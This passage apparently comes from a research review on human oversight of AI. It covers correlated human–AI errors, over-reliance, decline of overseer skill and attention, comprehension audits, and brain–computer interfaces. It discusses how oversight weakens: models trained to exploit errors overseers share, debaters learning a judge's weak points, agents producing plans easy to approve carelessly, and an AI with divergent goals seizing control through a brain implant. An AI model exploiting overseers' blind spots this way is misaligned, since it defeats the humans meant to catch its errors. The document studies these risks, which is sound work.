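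The assisted people's errors have become more like Sonnet's. *Correlated errors* are errors that two judges tend to make on the same items, so that neither catches the other's. Shi and colleagues measure them by how often both judges are wrong, compared with how often this would happen if their errors were unrelated:

C = P(both wrong) − P(person wrong) × P(AI wrong)

In the illustration, unaided people and Sonnet are both wrong on 220 items. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 130, so C is 0.09. When people have assistance, they and Sonnet are both wrong on 276 items, and C rises to 0.14.

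One item shows how this can happen. A user had asked a chatbot whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and people had to pick which of two nearly identical replies the user had preferred. Only one ended by asking about a film the user had watched. The user had preferred that reply, and all three people without AI help chose it. Sonnet's notes included the criticism that the question seemed "out of place without prior context", and all three people who read them chose the other reply.

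Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. In the lie-detection tasks, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but one of its other candidates was right, only 11 per cent of the people who picked a candidate picked the right one. They could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they may have been responding to how convincing its reasons were. Gemini's subquestions often left people little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96 per cent of the subquestions.

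These comparisons do not prove that assistance caused the losses. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random. The online workers were not experts, and experts might resist bad advice better. The assistants could not search the web, although the models could when they answered the factual questions alone. On one set of those questions, candidate answers lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points, and an assistant with a search engine might have done much less damage. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so the study cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model. But the share of AI errors that people corrected fell by a similar amount in both conditions, and Jain and colleagues, in a better-controlled experiment, observed over-reliance that would produce the same pattern.

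### Accuracy and usefulness as a check

AI help can make overseers more accurate but less useful as a check on the AI. People who used Gemini's subquestions were two points more accurate than unaided people, but they corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors.

Earlier sections treated the overseer's ability h as a single number, and here it needs two. Let h₁ be her accuracy on items the AI gets right, h₀ her accuracy on items it gets wrong, and p the AI's own accuracy. Then:

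h = p × h₁ + (1 − p) × h₀

Someone who copied every answer from Sonnet would have h₁ = 1 and h₀ = 0. She would score 65.3 per cent, better than the unaided people in the experiment, without ever correcting a mistake. As AI improves, overall accuracy becomes an even worse measure of a reviewer's usefulness. When the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, a one-point gain in h₁ adds 0.95 points to a reviewer's accuracy, while a one-point gain in h₀ adds only 0.05. A company that chooses review tools by how accurate they make its reviewers will tend to choose ones that encourage copying.

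Whether this matters depends on what the overseer's verdict is for. If a court only wants the right decision in each case, overall accuracy is the right measure, and copying a very good AI is sensible. If the programmer's approval is supposed to catch what the AI reviewer missed, only h₀ matters. h₀ also matters in training, where developers may reward a model for exactly the mistakes its overseers have learned to share.

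People do not always defer too much to AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examined teams that answered questions with AI help. The teams failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9 per cent of the cases where it could have helped them, and gave up correct answers because of AI advice in only 1.7 per cent. When two AI advisers agreed on a wrong answer, however, the rate at which teams gave up correct answers rose above 10 per cent.

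### Why not use a second AI?

Even if people are less accurate than AI and inclined to copy it, a second AI is not necessarily a better check, because AI systems share many of their mistakes. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between people and either model. A perfect router between the two models would score 74.9 per cent on the held-out items. Replacing one of the models with unaided people would raise that to at least 78.1 per cent, although the people were slightly less accurate than either model.

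Models' mistakes seem to overlap more as the models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for the agreement expected from their higher accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same, and also found that models from the same developer make more similar errors.

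Suppose one AI reviewer misses 10 per cent of bugs and another misses 20 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, 2 per cent of bugs will get past both. If the second reviewer misses every bug the first one misses, 10 per cent will get past both, and the second reviewer adds nothing. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses these two cases as limits to study AI overseers. It found that choosing models from different families made their errors less correlated but left a shared blind spot.

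An unaided person is thus useful partly because her mistakes differ from the AI's, and assistance can remove that difference. Shi and colleagues suggest getting her judgment before showing her any advice, or giving her evidence without a verdict, as Jain and colleagues did. Shi and colleagues have not tested either method on their own items. It is a further question whether her judgment must be independent of the AI's to count as human judgment at all.

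### The complementarity window

The *complementarity window* is the period in which a person plus an AI makes better judgments on a given task than the AI alone. While people are better than the AI, it is easy to keep the window open because they can ignore the AI's advice. Once the AI is better, the window stays open only if people can still correct some of the AI's errors and someone can tell which disagreements should be settled in their favor.

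Identifying those disagreements is already difficult. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, those rules averaged 0.3 points worse than the better of the person and the AI. The perfect router's 78.0 per cent shows how much people could contribute, but no method in the study came close to it.

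*Illustration 10: the same people with a better AI.* Suppose that AI accuracy rises from 65.3 to 95 per cent, while unaided people remain as accurate as before, both on items the AI gets right and on items it gets wrong. The table shows what a router has to sort in 1,000 items.

| AI accuracy | Person right, AI wrong | AI right, person wrong | Share of these items on which to trust the person |
|---|---|---|---|
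| 65.3% | 127 | 155 | 45% |
| 95% | 18 | 225 | 7% |

People can still correct 18 errors, some of which may be serious. But always accepting the person's answer when it differs from the AI's would do far more harm than good. The window for useful human oversight can close in practice while people still know things that the AI does not.

The evidence on whether the window is closing is mixed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results also included the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations. The 2024 figure was 0.23, but the margins of error overlap, so this is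 not clear evidence of a decline. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed studies, so it lags behind the newest models. Results were better when the person and the AI divided a task than when both did all of it, which suggests that better-designed teams could keep the window open longer.

The gains from routing seem to have declined, from 1.6 points for Jain and colleagues to 0.4 for Xu and colleagues and slightly below zero for Shi and colleagues. However, the later studies used different tasks and fitted their rules on separate data, which is a harder test.

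Shi and colleagues' difficulty in finding suitable tasks may be better evidence. They considered more than forty datasets, and the most common reason for excluding one was that an AI already did almost perfectly on it. In one test of spotting backdoors in code, an AI was right 95.8 per cent of the time, so a programmer might have little to add. Their results for the remaining tasks come from Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were no longer among the strongest models when the study appeared in October 2026.

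The period in which people can still improve on AI's results also ends at different times for different tasks. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed a simulated stock of goods with help from a language model and a standard ordering algorithm. They scored about 10 per cent higher than people using only the algorithm, and about 10 per cent higher than the model using the algorithm without people. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that adding the best human expert's predictions of which new ventures would succeed did not improve on the best model's predictions, though the experiment only combined finished predictions and did not let people and models work together.

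In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical reason for these differences. In their model, the value of advice depends on how much it adds to what a person already knows, minus the harm she does by misusing it. They focus on the mistake, described in the last section, of treating correlated evidence as independent. A doctor makes this mistake if she counts a test result once herself and again when she relies on an AI's diagnosis based partly on that result.

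The outcome then depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has:

- If they share little, the person and AI together do best at first, and the AI alone does best once it is good enough.
- If they share a moderate amount, a weak AI makes the person worse. The window opens only when the AI improves, and closes when it improves further.
- If they share a lot, the window never opens. The best judge is the person alone, and later the AI alone.

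In all three cases, the AI alone eventually does best if AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it. The second condition is the fixed-human assumption, applied to how well people use advice. The raters in the fact-checking study did get better at their task, but the AI they worked with stayed the same. Nobody has yet shown that people can improve quickly enough to keep up with an improving AI.

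Bridgers and colleagues would keep people involved even after the window closes, because people are the source of information about human values. For tasks that have a right answer, augmentation can keep the window open longer only if it raises h₀. If an overseer becomes faster or better informed but gets all her new knowledge from the AI she is checking, she may become much more accurate and still miss the same errors.

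## How long reliance on AI changes the overseer

The experiments on AI assistance lasted minutes or hours, and the fact-checkers who came back for later rounds got better. But someone who relies on AI for months or years might get worse. The fixed-human assumption would then be too optimistic, because the gap a(t) − h would widen even if AI stopped improving.

### The ironies of automation

Engineers met this problem long before language models existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described what happens to the operator of an industrial plant when a computer takes over most of the job:

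1. Designers automate what they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails.
2. He stops practising. His manual skills deteriorate, and knowledge he rarely uses becomes harder to recall.
3. He loses track of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it.
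4. The system fails, probably in an unusual way. He now needs more skill than the routine job ever required, and he has less.

Better automation fails less often, which gives the operator even less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training operators. She also cited studies of monitoring in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened.

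Her paper bases its argument on earlier studies of operators and reports no new experiment. It also warns that, while the first supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand, their successors would never acquire those skills. Programmers who learned to code before AI assistants existed may be in the same position as those first supervisors.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also predict a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers may train agents on users' approvals, including those of tired users who approve plans without reading them. Training could then favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval more likely. This is a position paper, and they have not tested the prediction.

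One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it works. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing.

### Learning a skill with AI help

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether people learn less when AI helps them. The researchers recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but did not know Trio, a Python library. Participants had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, either by hand or with an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. They then took a quiz without AI.

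The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and the group that coded by hand averaged 67 per cent. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test a skill that anyone reviewing AI-written code needs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant, as Anthropic reports in its account of the study:

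| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

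The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as those who worked without AI. The lowest scores came from people who had the assistant debug or check their code, which is close to how a programmer would use an AI reviewer. But the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been stronger programmers. The quiz also came right after the task. The experiment is good evidence that delegating to AI can stop a beginner from learning something new, but it did not test whether experts lose skills they already have.

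In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) followed 54 people for four months. Participants wrote essays in three sessions while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. One group used a language model, one used a search engine and one used no tools. The language-model group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote them accurately.

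Weaker connectivity during a task does not show that someone has lost an ability, since they may be doing less of the work. A fourth session was a better test because people who had used the language model had to write without it. However, only 18 people took part, and some of them made the opposite switch. The blog post "Clickbait Neuroscience" criticised both the study and its publicity. The study is weak evidence of lasting harm, and it did not test anyone's ability to check AI output.

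*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that, across controlled experiments, AI help repeatedly improved people's immediate performance but left their later unaided performance unchanged or worse, depending largely on how the interaction was designed. The paper does not claim that this proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

Some people do seem to learn well with AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site that does not enforce restrictions on AI. Yao checked which of them reached two elite contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with these contests selecting for people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. Both kinds of programmer can produce the same AI-assisted work, so an employer cannot tell from the work alone who would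 make a competent overseer.

*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers and found that 36.9 per cent described doing work that had previously been beyond their reach. Some also reported learning new skills with AI. But the survey question was what AI let them do that they could not do before, which invited them to report gains. Anthropic and OpenAI offer modes meant to teach, such as Claude Code's Learning mode and ChatGPT's Study Mode. Shen and Tamkin's results make such modes look promising, but their participants used an ordinary assistant rather than one of these modes.

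### Losing attention

A skilled overseer can miss an error because she has stopped looking for one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, each of the 36 participants completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks despite a defect in the other two. In one of those last two, a function totalled a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance was not zero.

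Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They nearly always did some checking beyond the required test, but about half the time those checks could not have revealed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This suggests that a single success can make people less careful, but the second figure comes from only six participants and the tasks varied in difficulty. Attention may also recover quickly. The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent after they saw their results on the first three tasks, though practice may explain some of the improvement.

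Skill also helped. Self-rated beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. However, there were only seven advanced programmers, and a single session cannot show how months of supervising agents would affect programmers.

### More output than people can read

Too many alerts can overwhelm an overseer whose skill and attention are intact. Many monitoring systems send only the riskiest cases to a person. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) object in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* that this treats the person's capacity as constant. They cite a survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not act on 67 per cent of them. They propose estimating how busy a submarine operator is from data such as depth and the number of nearby vessels, and holding back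 low-priority alerts at busy times. They have not yet tested whether those data predict how well people review.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of AI's work to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. In 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, they found that the median amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by 183 per cent between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

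People kept reviewing about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but by June 2026 their comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46 per cent of the early-2024 rate. For changes with traceable AI use, the figure was 36 per cent of that same rate. Among 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk, the share of changes that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to below 30 per cent, or to about 40 per cent in repositories that were active throughout.

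Reviewers were not necessarily working less. If a contributor submits 2.83 times as much code and each line gets 46 per cent as many comments, the contributor receives about 30 per cent more comments in total. This check is rough because the two figures cover different groups of contributors, but it suggests that the larger volume of code explains much of the decline in comments per line. Comments may also have become rarer because AI tools fixed minor problems before review. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive of reduced attention" and do not claim to have measured understanding.

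Open-source projects may also differ from AI companies, where the public evidence about reviewers' understanding is mostly testimony. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Oversight depends on experts like him, but his statement describes a change in habits and does not show whether he could still find a bug.

### Matching the remedy to the loss

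Suppose r is the share of code changes that an overseer reads, n is the chance that she examines a change closely when she reads it, and s is the chance that she recognises a bug when she examines it closely. The share of bugs she catches is:

c = r × n × s

*Illustration 11: three ways to catch fewer bugs.* In the baseline row, the programmer reads every change, examines 80 per cent of them closely and recognises 75 per cent of the bugs in those. Each of the other rows changes one of these three rates.

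| Situation | Reads (r) | Examines closely (n) | Recognises the bug (s) | Bugs caught (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100% | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| She loses skill | 100% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| She loses attention | 100% | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| The amount of code triples | 33% | 80% | 75% | 20% |

If all three losses happened together, she would catch 7 per cent of bugs. Training would do little to offset the extra code, because even perfect skill would raise her catch rate only from 20 to 27 per cent.

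Overseers who lose skill need practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator where that was impractical. She noted, however, that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of. Mitchell and colleagues also want overseers to practice, by regularly doing their underlying work without AI.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest countering lost attention with breaks, task rotation and planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them. Bainbridge warned against artificially making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. If people relax after one success, as *Looks Fine to Me* suggests, planted errors might also have to be frequent.

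Practice and breaks would not let the programmer read three times as much code, but an organisation can automate routine checks, limit what agents may do without approval, or produce less code. Automated checks save her time, but if an AI does the checking, she is relying on AI again.

### Requiring people to understand

*Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*, the least a person must understand about a task for her oversight to remain meaningful. A programmer could forget a language's syntax and still be above the threshold, but she would need to know what must always be true of the program, how it could fail and why its designers built it that way. Below the threshold, she could still click "approve", but she could not work out what went wrong when something unexpected happened.

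Lin and colleagues argue that oversight tends to collapse at a threshold instead of declining gradually. Their position paper does not say where that threshold lies for any job. In *Looks Fine to Me*, success rose with each level of experience, which looks more gradual, but participants rated their own experience on a three-level scale, which is too coarse to rule out a threshold.

*Comprehension audits*, which Bodkin and colleagues propose, would put such a requirement into practice at AI companies. An audit would work like this:

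1. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, partly at random.
2. They call in the people responsible at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram.
3. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people explain what they built, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions.
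4. At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the field itself often does not know.
5. If the team fails, the company pauses the release of every system that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team can show that it understands. Repeated failures suspend the team's authority to release anything.

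In one fictional example from the paper, software tests many training configurations and automatically promotes the best result. The team leader says it excludes runs that stop early, but the code fills in their missing scores with the median, so an unfinished run could win. The team fails, even though people had reviewed every change to the software.

Auditors would see only a sample. If teams would fail a share f of all possible audits, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is:

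P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 25 per cent, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If f is 5 per cent, 17 audits have a 58 per cent chance, and it takes 90 to reach 99 per cent. Detecting a widespread loss of understanding therefore takes far fewer audits than detecting an isolated one.

The prospect of an audit might also make people check more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and deferred less to automation. This is evidence against an inevitable decline, but it concerns attention, and accountability would not give a reviewer skills she never learned or more time to read.

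Nobody has piloted comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, plus the time to bring the auditors in. The pilot could show whether auditors agree on grades, but if nearly every team passed, it could not show whether the teams understood their work or the audits were too easy.

The larger burden would be passing the audits. Human review can already limit the speed of AI research, and people take longer to understand a change well enough to defend it than to approve it. A company that took the audits seriously could move only as fast as its staff could learn what its AI systems had done, so it might fall behind its competitors.

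## Overseers with brain–computer interfaces

Practice, breaks and audits can keep an overseer's performance from declining, but they leave her brain as it is. A brain–computer interface (BCI) might improve her ability to think, in which case even the fixed-biology reading of the fixed-human assumption would be false.

### From neurons to words

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe the implant of a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that had paralysed him and left his speech very hard to understand. The system turns his attempts to speak into text:

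1. Four arrays of 64 electrodes each record the activity of neurons in the part of his brain that controls speech.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is attempting.
3. A language model finds the most likely words in a vocabulary of more than 125,000, which leaves some doubt about who wrote a word that the model guessed.
4. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic version of his old voice can read them aloud.

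Two further decoders turn imagined hand movements into cursor movements and clicks.

This implant only reads from the brain. Others also write to it, usually by stimulating the tissue with electricity. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI and neural interfaces, describes adaptive deep brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease by adjusting its pulses to the brain activity it records. Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* describes a stroke patient whose single implant both stimulates the brain and controls a computer. Its maker, Cortec, believes this is the first such case. These devices change patterns of brain activity to treat an illness and don't deliver facts or ideas.

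### Human trials in late 2026

The man with ALS used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job. He rated 53 per cent of his sentences as exactly right without correction and 26 per cent as mostly correct, and he corrected another 13 per cent.

Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, runs larger trials. Reuters reported 21 participants in January 2026, up from 12 the previous September. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that there were more than 30 by November, and that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a late-stage trial that could support an application to sell the implant. Paradromics (2026), a competitor, says its first participant, a woman in her sixties, has used its implant to talk to her grandchildren by phone. Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading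 its device through the jugular vein. It stopped enrolling patients for its second-generation device in November because of a problem with the lead that connects the electrodes to the electronics, according to Huxiu's Chinese report *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026).

| Implant | People | Recording channels | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card and colleagues' system | 1 | 256 | 56 words a minute; 2.9 bits per second with a cursor |
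| Neuralink | More than 30 | 1,024 in the first patient | Over 10 bits per second with a cursor for one participant |
| Paradromics | First long-term implant in June 2026 | Hundreds | Speech in real time |
| Synchron, first generation | 10 | Electrodes on a stent in a vein | Stable signal for 12 months |

*From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (Tesla North, 2026) reports the Neuralink rate and gives 8 to 10 bits per second as the usual rate for an able-bodied person with a mouse. Several participants have exceeded that. This is a remarkable result for someone who cannot move, but an able-bodied programmer would need brain surgery and would then use a computer only about as well as she does now.

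More electrodes don't automatically mean better performance. About 870 of the 1,024 electrodes in Neuralink's first patient lost contact with his brain, according to the website Live in the Future. Engineers improved the software for the remaining 150 or so, and he then did better than before the loss. The long-term risks are uncertain. Tu's (2026) review, *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, found that patient groups were small and sometimes overlapped, and that long-term monitoring was incomplete. Patients who cannot speak or move may reasonably accept risks that a healthy overseer would not.

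### Three uses in oversight

Advocates of BCIs for AI safety have three different uses in mind, and each would improve a different part of oversight.

- *Enhancement* would improve the overseer's own thinking. She could understand more of what an AI produced and catch errors that she now misses.
- *Merging* would join her to an AI so closely that the two worked as one mind. It is supposed to stop her falling behind, because her ability would rise with the AI's.
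- *Better data* would leave her ability unchanged but give developers a fuller record of her reactions. That would improve the feedback they train AI systems on.

The trials provide some evidence about reading signals, which all three uses need. They don't test whether an implant improves anyone's judgment.

### Is communication the bottleneck?

Faster input and output help an overseer only as far as communication is what slows her down. Suppose she spends a share c of her reviewing time on communication, meaning getting information in and verdicts out, and the rest on thinking. If an implant makes communication k times as fast, her reviews speed up by a factor of:

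speed-up = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/k)

*Illustration 12: faster communication or faster thinking.* The table compares an implant that makes communication ten times as fast with one that makes thinking twice as fast.

| Share of time spent on communication | Speed-up from communication 10 times as fast | Speed-up from thinking twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 1.05 |

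The man with ALS was roughly in the bottom row, since he could think well but could hardly get a sentence out. A programmer who reviews code is probably nearer the top row, where even instantaneous communication would make her only 1.11 times as fast. In a comment under the post *We have to Upgrade*, the researcher Carl Shulman places the bottleneck in "human thinking speeds, not communication bandwidth".

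The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister compared typing, movement, perception and memory, and found that people handle about 10 bits per second in all of them. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. For instance, choosing between two equally likely keys counts as one bit, and pressing the same key harder adds no bits.

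*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports Zheng and Meister's estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, 100 million times what comes out in behaviour. An overseer's eyes already supply much more information than she can use, so the bottleneck seems to be inside the brain. Paradromics' *Think Fast* gives the company's device a benchmark rate of more than 200 bits per second. This is the device's capacity, and if the estimate of 10 bits per second for behaviour is right, it is at least 20 times what a person could use.

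The limit of 10 bits per second may not be firm. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that it seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which carries far more information. This objection matters little for oversight, because checking code or judging a debate is deliberate thought. A more serious doubt is that every estimate comes from people acting through their natural bodies. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* points out that an implant would change the output channel, which might remove some of the limit. Speech already carries about 39 bits per second by one estimate, so the figure of 10 is best treated as an order of magnitude.

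A higher limit on output wouldn't much help a reviewer who has read the code but doesn't yet know whether it works. In the form of debate that requires the least reading, a judge could already take in the few bits she needs within seconds.

### Improving the thinking itself

Developers could also design implants to improve how well people think. niplav lists some possibilities, including more reliable long-term memory and a working memory that holds about eleven items instead of seven. A programmer with a larger working memory could follow a value through more functions before losing track, which might help her find bugs that reading faster would not reveal.

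Nobody knows how to build such an implant. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, TsviBT argues that the main obstacle is software, because programmers don't know how a computer should change the brain's signals to make them more useful for difficult problems. He proposes avoiding this problem by connecting distant areas of the same brain with electrodes and wires and letting the neurons learn to use the new connections. He expects this to help because long-range wiring makes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that it matters for intelligence.

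TsviBT estimates that current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections and that a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. The million is an informed guess, and the true requirement could be much lower or higher. Reaching it from Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes would take about ten doublings. The electrodes would also have to change, because according to TsviBT they currently kill more neurons than they record, and a thousand times as much damage might reduce ability more than the added connections improved it.

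One possible workaround is to use living cells instead of wires. In November 2026 Neuralink received a US patent on an interface made of neurons grown outside the body, as Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) reports. Surgeons would lay these neurons on the brain's surface and let them grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read their activity, and light would write to them. The patent doesn't show that the method works in people.

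Shulman argues that much of the variation in people's cognitive ability comes from early brain development, so an adult brain may have limited room for improvement. Better hardware wouldn't remove this difficulty. He expects the available enhancements to keep people level with advanced AI for a few weeks or months at most, so their benefit would have to come from better decisions early on, such as aligning the first advanced systems. This agrees with the Elo calculations, in which a one-off gain helps most while the gap is still small. The time needed for the research is a separate obstacle.

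Linking two people's brains might be easier than rewiring one. TsviBT thinks it could need about a hundredth as many connections, or roughly 10,000. Two reviewers could then share a suspicion that neither could put into words. There would be no AI in the link to worry about, but TsviBT is unsure whether it would make anyone much better at solving hard problems. It might also make the pair less useful as a check, because two people who share half-formed impressions could easily come to share mistakes.

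### Merging with an AI

Musk hopes brain–computer interfaces will merge people with AI, not just improve their memory. Vance writes in *The Merge* that people in Silicon Valley use the title phrase for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. In a 2017 explanation to the blogger Tim Urban, quoted by niplav, Musk said that most people already feel that their hunger and their reasoning both belong to them, although different parts of the brain produce them. An AI could become a "tertiary layer" of the same kind. "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you," he said. If the AI solved a problem, the person would feel that she had solved it.

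This feeling is a large part of the problem for oversight. Suppose the programmer is checking code that an AI wrote, and a comparably capable AI in her head does most of the checking. Her approvals may become much more accurate, but the AI in her head is also the kind of system that needs oversight, so somebody has to find out whether it is reliable.

If a brain–computer interface delivers the AI's verdict as the overseer's own thought, she is badly placed to notice that she relies on it too much, because over-reliance would feel the same as thinking. Nobody can ask for her judgment before she receives the verdict, or show her the evidence without it. Unless she could switch the link off and check the work again, nobody could measure how many of the AI's errors she could still catch.

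A full merge also requires an implant that writes to the brain. niplav warns that this would give an untrustworthy AI a new way to take control of a person. People have some practice at resisting manipulation through speech and text, but none at resisting an adversary that acts directly on their neurons. Someone other than the AI could also attack through the implant. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* discusses "brainjacking", in which an attacker tampers with an implant over its wireless connection and alters how it stimulates the brain. Restricting the implant to reading from the brain would remove the danger of direct takeover but give up most of the merge.

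Shulman objects that nobody should give an AI access to their brain if they distrust it, and that an AI that really was trying to help would understand them well enough through ordinary speech.

The advocates' best reply is that a merge was never meant to be a form of supervision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that two species which both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people and AI should become one team. Supervision matters when the supervisor and the AI may want different things, so it would be unnecessary if they had become a single agent with one set of goals.

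This reply assumes that a merge would preserve human control, which is what it needs to show. Connecting two minds doesn't give them the same goals. Musk's comparison with hunger obscures this difficulty because, as niplav notes, the parts of the brain behind hunger are not a more intelligent planner with aims of their own. If the AI's goals differed from the person's, it would have a reason to get rid of her influence. Even if their goals matched, she would become the slowest part of the system once the AI was better at most of the work, and companies whose AI had no human attached could move faster. A merge could preserve human control only if somebody had already made the AI safe to merge with.

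A more modest version avoids most of these objections. The programmer could connect her brain to a weak AI that people already understand well, and the two could check a stronger AI together. The weak AI would be part of a chain of overseers, and the stronger one would not be connected to her brain. But she could also use the weak AI through a screen. niplav argues that a BCI only lets people do faster what they could already do at a keyboard, and speed helps little if thinking is the bottleneck. Paradromics' chief executive, Matt Angle, describes something similar when he calls his company's work a "conduit between human intention and AI". He expects it to improve communication by letting users query and control AI models more effectively.

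### Learning from the overseer's brain

Supplying better training data is the least technically demanding use of brain–computer interfaces, since it needs only an implant that reads brain activity, and perhaps only sensors outside the skull. When a programmer compares two pieces of AI-written code, developers usually learn which one she preferred. Brain recordings might also show how strong the preference was, or that she approved despite some doubt. In a debate, this would give developers more information for training the debaters than a single verdict does. In iterated amplification, developers could train the model to imitate her brain activity as well as her words, in the hope that it would reach her answers in a similar way.

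Before the signals could be used, developers would need to match patterns of brain activity to reactions such as doubt or disgust. Some of the structures involved lie deep in the brain, whereas the electrodes used by Card and colleagues and in Neuralink's first patient were placed in the motor cortex. There is also probably no place in the brain where developers could read off what a person ultimately wants. niplav doubts that the brain keeps its final goals separate from its plans for reaching them.

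Even a perfect recording of an overseer's brain activity would include her mistakes. If a bug fools a programmer completely, her brain activity will show sincere approval, and a model trained on it will learn to accept the bug. The recordings could help when she had a doubt she didn't mention or had stopped paying attention. In the second case, developers could discard the approval or ask her to look again. But training debaters on such recordings could also teach them a judge's weak points more precisely than training on her verdicts alone.

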